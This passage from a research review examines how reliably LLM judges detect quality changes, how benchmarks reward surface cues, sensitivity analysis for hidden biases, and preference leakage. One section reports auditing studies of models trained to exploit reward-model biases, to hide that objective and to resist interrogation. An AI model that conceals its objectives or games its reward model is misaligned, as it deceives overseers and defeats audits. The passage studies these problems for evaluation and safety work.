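| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't matter, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should. The two judges with the highest S have the lowest R, so a study that measured only bias would have ranked them first.

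Noise explains little of the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own grade only 41% of the time, but when a cut-off converted its grades into verdicts, the verdict changed on 8.3% of the quality-preserving edits, compared with 56.1% of the quality-changing ones. The low values of R are harder to interpret. A judge might lower its grade for an overclaim without crossing the cut-off, and GLM's grades were so coarse that they allowed only two usable cut-offs.

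The high average for S comes from 96 edits to formatting, formality or the order of clauses. Chen and colleagues also planned two kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence, but dropped both because the annotators disagreed about whether the claim had stayed the same. Some of the early padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after a filter removed these, one annotator thought that explaining a term changed the claim. The S of 0.945 therefore doesn't cover changes in length, and the padding in other studies may also add more meaning than it appears to.

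All seven judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits. The average gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 19, but the two groups overlap. Judges reacted to 44.5% of stronger quantifiers (such as "all" for "some"), 37.9% of removed conditions, 23.5% of added intensifiers and 21.0% of removed hedges. Chen and colleagues count removed conditions as strength edits, although a claim without its conditions arguably covers more cases. Moving them to the scope group would widen the gap to about 16 points. Judges may miss removed hedges because a deletion leaves no visible trace, but that wouldn't explain why they miss added intensifiers almost as often.

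The paper's abstract also says that pressure to be accurate pushes scope and strength in opposite directions. The researchers haven't run that experiment.

### Do judges miss changes on other criteria?

These results may not apply to stronger judges or to other criteria, because all seven judges are small or inexpensive models and all the edits concern overclaiming. Chen and colleagues say they tested four domains but don't give separate results for each.

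Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found much higher sensitivity when the criterion was whether a technical standard cited in an answer was still in force. They paired the same answer with two versions of the question, one dated before the standard was replaced and one dated after. GPT-5.5 correctly objected at the later date but not the earlier one in 46 of 48 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43, Claude Opus 4.5 in at least 34 and Gemma 4 26B in 31. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much stronger than Chen and colleagues' judges, but Gemma is about the size of Mistral Small and Nemotron, so the criterion probably matters as well.

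Even those judges could become less sensitive when the prompt contained a misleading aid. Shah and colleagues added a line from an incomplete record that listed replaced standards as still in force. On the 24 affected standards, GPT-5.5's correct objections fell from 23 to 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 23 to 1, although both judges still had access to the old and new standards.

A judge can also react to the right edits for the wrong reason. Without the record, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had only updated. In all eight cases, the two documents had nearly identical titles. The judge may assume that a newer document with a similar title replaces the older one, which is often true but isn't the criterion.

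On safety benchmarks, judges missed changes that should have been obvious. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on answers edited to change their quality. On average, the judges gave the expected verdict on 63% of the edited answers on HarmBench and 50% on FORTRESS. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only about ten answers.

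### Reversing the answer, then the criterion

A September 2026 study tested whether a judge that grades against a written rubric responds to a complete reversal. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took criteria that doctors had written for HealthBench's medical conversations. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer that met it and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged the two answers separately, with these results for 493 pairs:

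| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the good answer and failed the bad one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the good answer and passed the bad one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Gave both the same verdict | 219 | 44.4% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of pairs, so 37.7% is better than guessing but still poor. About 60% of the verdicts on individual answers were correct.

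The table also shows a weakness in R, which counts any change of verdict as a success. This judge has an R of 0.556, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5 on overclaiming, yet nearly a third of its changes were in the wrong direction. R should count only changes in the right direction.

Mistral-7B may have caused some of the errors, since it is a small model and may not have written the answers as requested. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs but don't report how many were clearly correct. The format may also matter. In KC's test, a compressed version of the same judge saw both answers together and preferred the undamaged one 81.5% of the time in English. That test used only ten original answers, and some of the damage, such as missing sentences, was easy to see.

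Bagaria and colleagues then kept the answers the same and reversed the criteria. The judge changed its verdict for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, it failed the answer under both versions, which isn't always a mistake. If the criterion "advises the patient to stop the drug" becomes "advises the patient to continue the drug", an answer that doesn't mention the drug should fail both.

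They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. Its accuracy, averaged over passes and fails, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact dose, whoever grades them. The classifier's accuracy could be due to these differences in difficulty or to the judge reacting to the wording of the criterion. Difficulty would be the better explanation if doctors' verdicts on the same answers were just as predictable from the criteria.

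### Test sets that reward surface cues

A judge can also look accurate because the test set is easy to solve without reading for quality. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the preferred answer in public test sets from surface features alone: length, counts of things like punctuation and hedges, and short sequences of letters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench. (The fifth set, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of pairs.)

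These classifiers learned from each set's own labels, so the figures show which cues are available, not that any judge uses them. The letter sequences can also carry some meaning, since many words fit in five letters. The researchers could train a classifier on one set and test it on another for only two combinations. The classifiers did much worse in these tests, so many of the cues are specific to one set.

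Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the preferred answers in *RewardBench* about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by favouring longer answers. But Chen and colleagues found that the preferred answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is therefore right 59.7% of the time, so the benchmark rewards a bias towards brevity.

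The overall figure conceals larger differences between categories, which *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) had already measured:

| RewardBench category | Pairs | Longer answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 29.6% |
| Maths | 447 | 6.5% |
| Coding | 984 | 35.7% |
| Safety | 740 | 41.9% |

A rule that picks the longer answer in Chat and the shorter one everywhere else would be correct up to 70% of the time, depending on how many pairs have answers of equal length. The maths figure is probably so low because the correct solutions came from people and the incorrect ones from language models, which tend to write more.

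*RM-Bench* (2024) comes closest to chance because it varies style deliberately, for example by comparing a concise correct answer with a verbose wrong one. Such designs still need checking one subset at a time, because Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting were strong signs of a rejected answer in RewardBench 2's Focus subset.

MT-Bench differs because its labels are human votes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings, even after adjusting for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. If people want the detail in longer answers, a judge that ignores length will disappoint them. Lamparth and colleagues cite two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people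 preferred the longer answer.

### What an accuracy figure can support

A judge can rank high on one test set and low on another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Anyone who claims that a judge is accurate therefore needs to name the test set.

Agreement rates also include agreement by luck. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

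κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48. Luck alone can't explain so low a figure, because with two equally common verdicts e is 0.5 and κ would be 0.70. Their agreement rate leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them, so much of the drop may come from judges failing to recognise ties.

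Agreement of 85% is well above the 67.4% achievable from surface cues alone, so the judges must also be using something else. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting "validation power", the gap between how often people agree with the labels and how often a surface classifier does. If the gap is close to zero, a high score on the test set is no evidence that a judge can recognise quality.

Even with a wide gap, the overall score doesn't show how much a judge depends on the cues. Suppose the surface cue points to the right answer in 67 of 100 pairs and to the wrong one in the other 33. One judge gets 57 of the 67 and 28 of the 33 right. Another gets all 67 right but only 18 of the 33, little better than guessing. Both are 85% accurate. Reporting accuracy separately for the pairs where the cue misleads would distinguish the two judges, and it requires no new labels.

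## How large could an unmeasured bias be?

Any audit can miss a bias, but a tester can still ask how strong a missed bias would have to be to overturn a result, such as one model's lead over another. If the bias would have to be stronger than any yet measured, the result is fairly safe. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

### From smoking to the E-value

The method grew out of the dispute over whether cigarettes cause cancer. One early study found that smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied that, to explain the whole difference in risk, such a gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiply the cancer risk by at least 10.73.

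Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, showed that even this gene would be too weak. If a hidden factor is a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the chance of the outcome by b, it can inflate the ratio between the groups by at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

With a and b both equal to 10.73, this is 5.63, so smoking would still nearly double the risk (10.73 / 5.63 = 1.91). When a and b are equal, the smallest value that could explain away an observed ratio R is

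R + √(R(R − 1))

This figure is now called the E-value, and for smoking it is 20.95. The formula needs no assumptions about the hidden factor, but it only gives the strength such a factor would need and doesn't show whether one exists. For regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) introduced a similar measure, the robustness value, in *Making sense of sensitivity*. It would suit regression estimates of self-preference such as those of Spiliopoulou and colleagues.

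### Could a hidden attribute erase a 56–44 lead?

Suppose a judge gives model A 56% of the wins against model B, and an unmeasured attribute unrelated to quality occurs in 70% of A's answers and 40% of B's. If the two models were equally good, how strongly would the judge have to favour that attribute to produce this result?

Assume that the attribute adds s points to an answer's chance of winning when the other answer lacks it, and has no effect when both or neither have it. If it occurs independently in the two answers, only A's answer has it in 42% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.6) and only B's in 12% (0.3 × 0.4). The attribute therefore adds this much to A's win rate:

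0.42s − 0.12s = 0.30s

A is six points above an even split, so s must be 20 points. The judge would have to pick the answer with the attribute 70% of the time when the two answers were otherwise equal.

The E-value is consistent with this. The ratio of A's wins to B's is 1.27, which gives an E-value of 1.86, so at least one of a and b must reach 1.86. In the example, the attribute appears only in A's answer 3.5 times as often as it appears only in B's, and having it raises the chance of winning from 30% to 70%, a factor of 2.33. Both numbers are well above 1.86 because the E-value is the minimum strength a hidden factor would need, and most factors of that strength would not be enough.

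The required shift, s, depends on how much more common the attribute is in A's answers. If the gap were only 15 points, s would have to be 40. If it were below 12 points, no preference could erase the lead, because s would have to exceed 50. With 500 comparisons, the 95% interval for the 56% runs from about 51.6% to 60.4%, and a shift of between five and six points would bring the lower end down to 50%.

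The calculation assumes that the shift is the same in every comparison, regardless of how much the two answers differ in quality. It also considers only one attribute at a time, although two attributes with the same uneven distribution and shifts of 10 points each would have the same combined effect as one with a shift of 20 points. For an unknown attribute, the 70% and 40% figures would also be unknown.

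Biases that researchers have already measured give some idea of how large an unmeasured one could be. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares the robustness value of an ordinary causal estimate with the influence of known confounders. For LLM judges, Soumik's markdown test provides a benchmark. Four of the five judges had a net preference for markdown of 40 points or more. A net preference of 40 points means winning 70% to 30%, a shift of 20 points from an even split, so a bias large enough to erase the lead is realistic. However, Soumik's pairs had the same content, and the shift would probably be smaller between answers that differed in quality.

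### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, try to limit the damage from biases that a tester can measure but not explain. A judge scores a fixed batch of answers. The tester changes one answer in a way that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting, has the judge score the batch again, and repeats this many times. The judge's sensitivity, Δ, is the typical distance between the original list of scores and the new one (the root mean square). The method then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The result is a guarantee that

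P(an edit moves the adjusted scores by more than τ) ≤ δ

where τ is the tolerance, 0.5 in the headline results, and δ is the permitted failure rate, 0.01.

Feuer and colleagues describe the noise as what limits the bias, an idea borrowed from differential privacy, where noise hides any one person's data. But their theorem puts an upper limit on the noise:

σ ≤ (τ − Δ√(2/δ)) / k

Here σ is the size of the noise and k grows with the number of scores. The guarantee allows *less* noise for a more sensitive judge, and it would also hold with no noise. Shrinking the gaps between scores makes the guarantee possible. With δ at 0.01, √(2/δ) is about 14, so Δ must be below 0.035. If a judge's measured sensitivity is 0.2, the method must shrink every gap to less than 18% of its original size.

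Shrinking the gaps between scores doesn't correct a biased ranking. If a judge gives 8 to an answer in markdown and 6 to an equally good one in plain prose, shrinking the gap to 17% of its size still leaves the markdown answer 0.34 points ahead. Real differences in quality shrink by the same factor. The adjusted scores may still help keep readers from reading much into small gaps.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, mostly above 80%. Feuer and colleagues present this as evidence that the method preserves useful information. It does, but it would also preserve a bias in the original rankings. Comparing both the original and adjusted rankings with human rankings would show whether the adjustment improved them.

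The guarantee applies to the chosen batch and edits. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that it extends to unknown biases only if the judge is no more sensitive to them than to the measured ones. Nobody can check this for an undiscovered bias. In Soumik's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured expanded answers but strongly favoured markdown. A tester who had measured only its response to length would have badly underestimated the effect of formatting. The definition also considers a change to one answer at a time, whereas a real bias affects every answer with the attribute.

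### How many biases do audits miss?

The chance that a large bias remains after an audit depends on the audit's recall, the share of existing biases that it finds. Nobody knows how many natural biases an evaluator has, so researchers estimate recall by planting biases and counting how many are found. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues found 34 of 40 planted biases. Other researchers have made the task harder by training models to hide what they have learned.

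In 2025, Anthropic ran an "auditing game" with a model it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of researchers who investigated the model found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt that model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Then they trained it to prefer answers that exploited 47 of these biases. The model began to exploit the other five too, so it had apparently learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models. After further training to resist interrogation, it almost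 never revealed this objective to an automated questioner. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but the researchers didn't run an auditing game and don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

A team can win this game by discovering the general aim without listing the biases, so three wins out of four doesn't mean that audits find 75% of biases. The teams also audit the model that exploits the biases, and an audit of the reward model itself might find more or fewer of them.

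AI auditors have done worse than the human teams. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another process pooled the findings of many agents. A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

*AuditBench* shows how much such figures depend on how the bias was planted. Its 56 models contain 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and opposition to AI regulation, each planted in four ways. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% for the planting method that was easiest to detect and 22.2% for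 the hardest. Since the behaviours were the same, recall measured on biases planted one way may not apply to those planted another way, let alone to natural ones.

### Do planted biases resemble natural ones?

Planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones. Someone had to describe each one to plant it, so an auditor can describe it too. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a bias changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas natural behaviours may be more diffuse. The test is harder than a real audit in another respect, because their models had learned not to confess, and there is no reason to expect a reward model to hide a preference for triple spaces.

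One naturally occurring case suggests how such biases are discovered. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

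Someone noticed and named this bias before anyone measured it, and no audit of the reward signal found it. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, a safety researcher asked OpenAI to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in an investigation of the chatbot's verbal tics. A bias towards a less memorable word, or towards a way of arguing, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

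### Preference leakage

A hidden bias distorts a ranking most when it consistently favours one competitor. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) documented a likely case. Developers often train a "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". If the teacher or a related model later acts as judge, it may favour the student. An ordinary check for self-preference wouldn't test for this, because the judge wrote neither answer.

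Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B, and had the teachers judge the students against each other. For each student, the leakage score is

(win rate from its own teacher − average) / average

where the average is over its own teacher and its rival's teacher. The researchers then took the mean for the two students. If both teachers give their own student 60% of the wins, the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

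| Teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If both teachers were equally biased, a score of 23.6% would mean that each added about 12 points to its student's win rate, twice the 6 points needed to erase the 56–44 lead.

Li and colleagues conclude that most of these judges favour their own students, but the score measures only how far two judges disagree, and both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. If GPT-4o split its verdicts evenly and Gemini gave its own student 70% of the wins, the score would be 20.8%, even though only Gemini had a preference. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that those two are unbiased either, since judges that share a bias agree with each other.

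Leakage was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the model the student was trained on. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Using a different model from the same series therefore reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Developers rarely disclose which models' answers they trained on, so a tester may not know which judges are related to a student.

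The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. To test whether style was responsible, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. Because these reductions are similar, rewriting of any kind may have caused much of each one, which a neutral paraphrase would have tested.

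The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, on two leaderboards. The models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. But the two leaderboards also use different prompts, which could easily account for a difference that small.

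On comparisons that people had labelled, GPT-4 erred in favour of its students more often than against them, by 17.8 percentage points. Prompting it to avoid the bias didn't help (18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a held-out set of comparisons reduced the difference to 7.3 points. This adjustment requires the tester to know which models are the judge's students.

### Repeated training

Leakage can persist through a second round of training. Li and colleagues trained new Mistral models on answers from the Mistral students, without using any answers by GPT-4o or Gemini. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged the new models, the leakage score was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, compared with 23.6% for the original students.

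When developers train each new model on answers that an evaluator preferred, a small bias can also grow. Suppose an irrelevant phrase occurs in 10% of a model's answers, and the evaluator prefers the answer with the phrase in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. The developer samples two answers to each prompt, trains the next model on the winner, and repeats the process. If p is the share of answers with the phrase, each round changes it to

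p + 0.2p(1 − p)

provided that each model uses the phrase as often as its training data does. The share rises to 11.8% after one round, 22% after five and 43% after ten. An audit after one round could easily dismiss the change, and by the tenth the phrase is in nearly half of all answers.

The habit of mentioning goblins spread through OpenAI's models in a similar way. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop during training carried it from the Nerdy personality into ChatGPT's other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.
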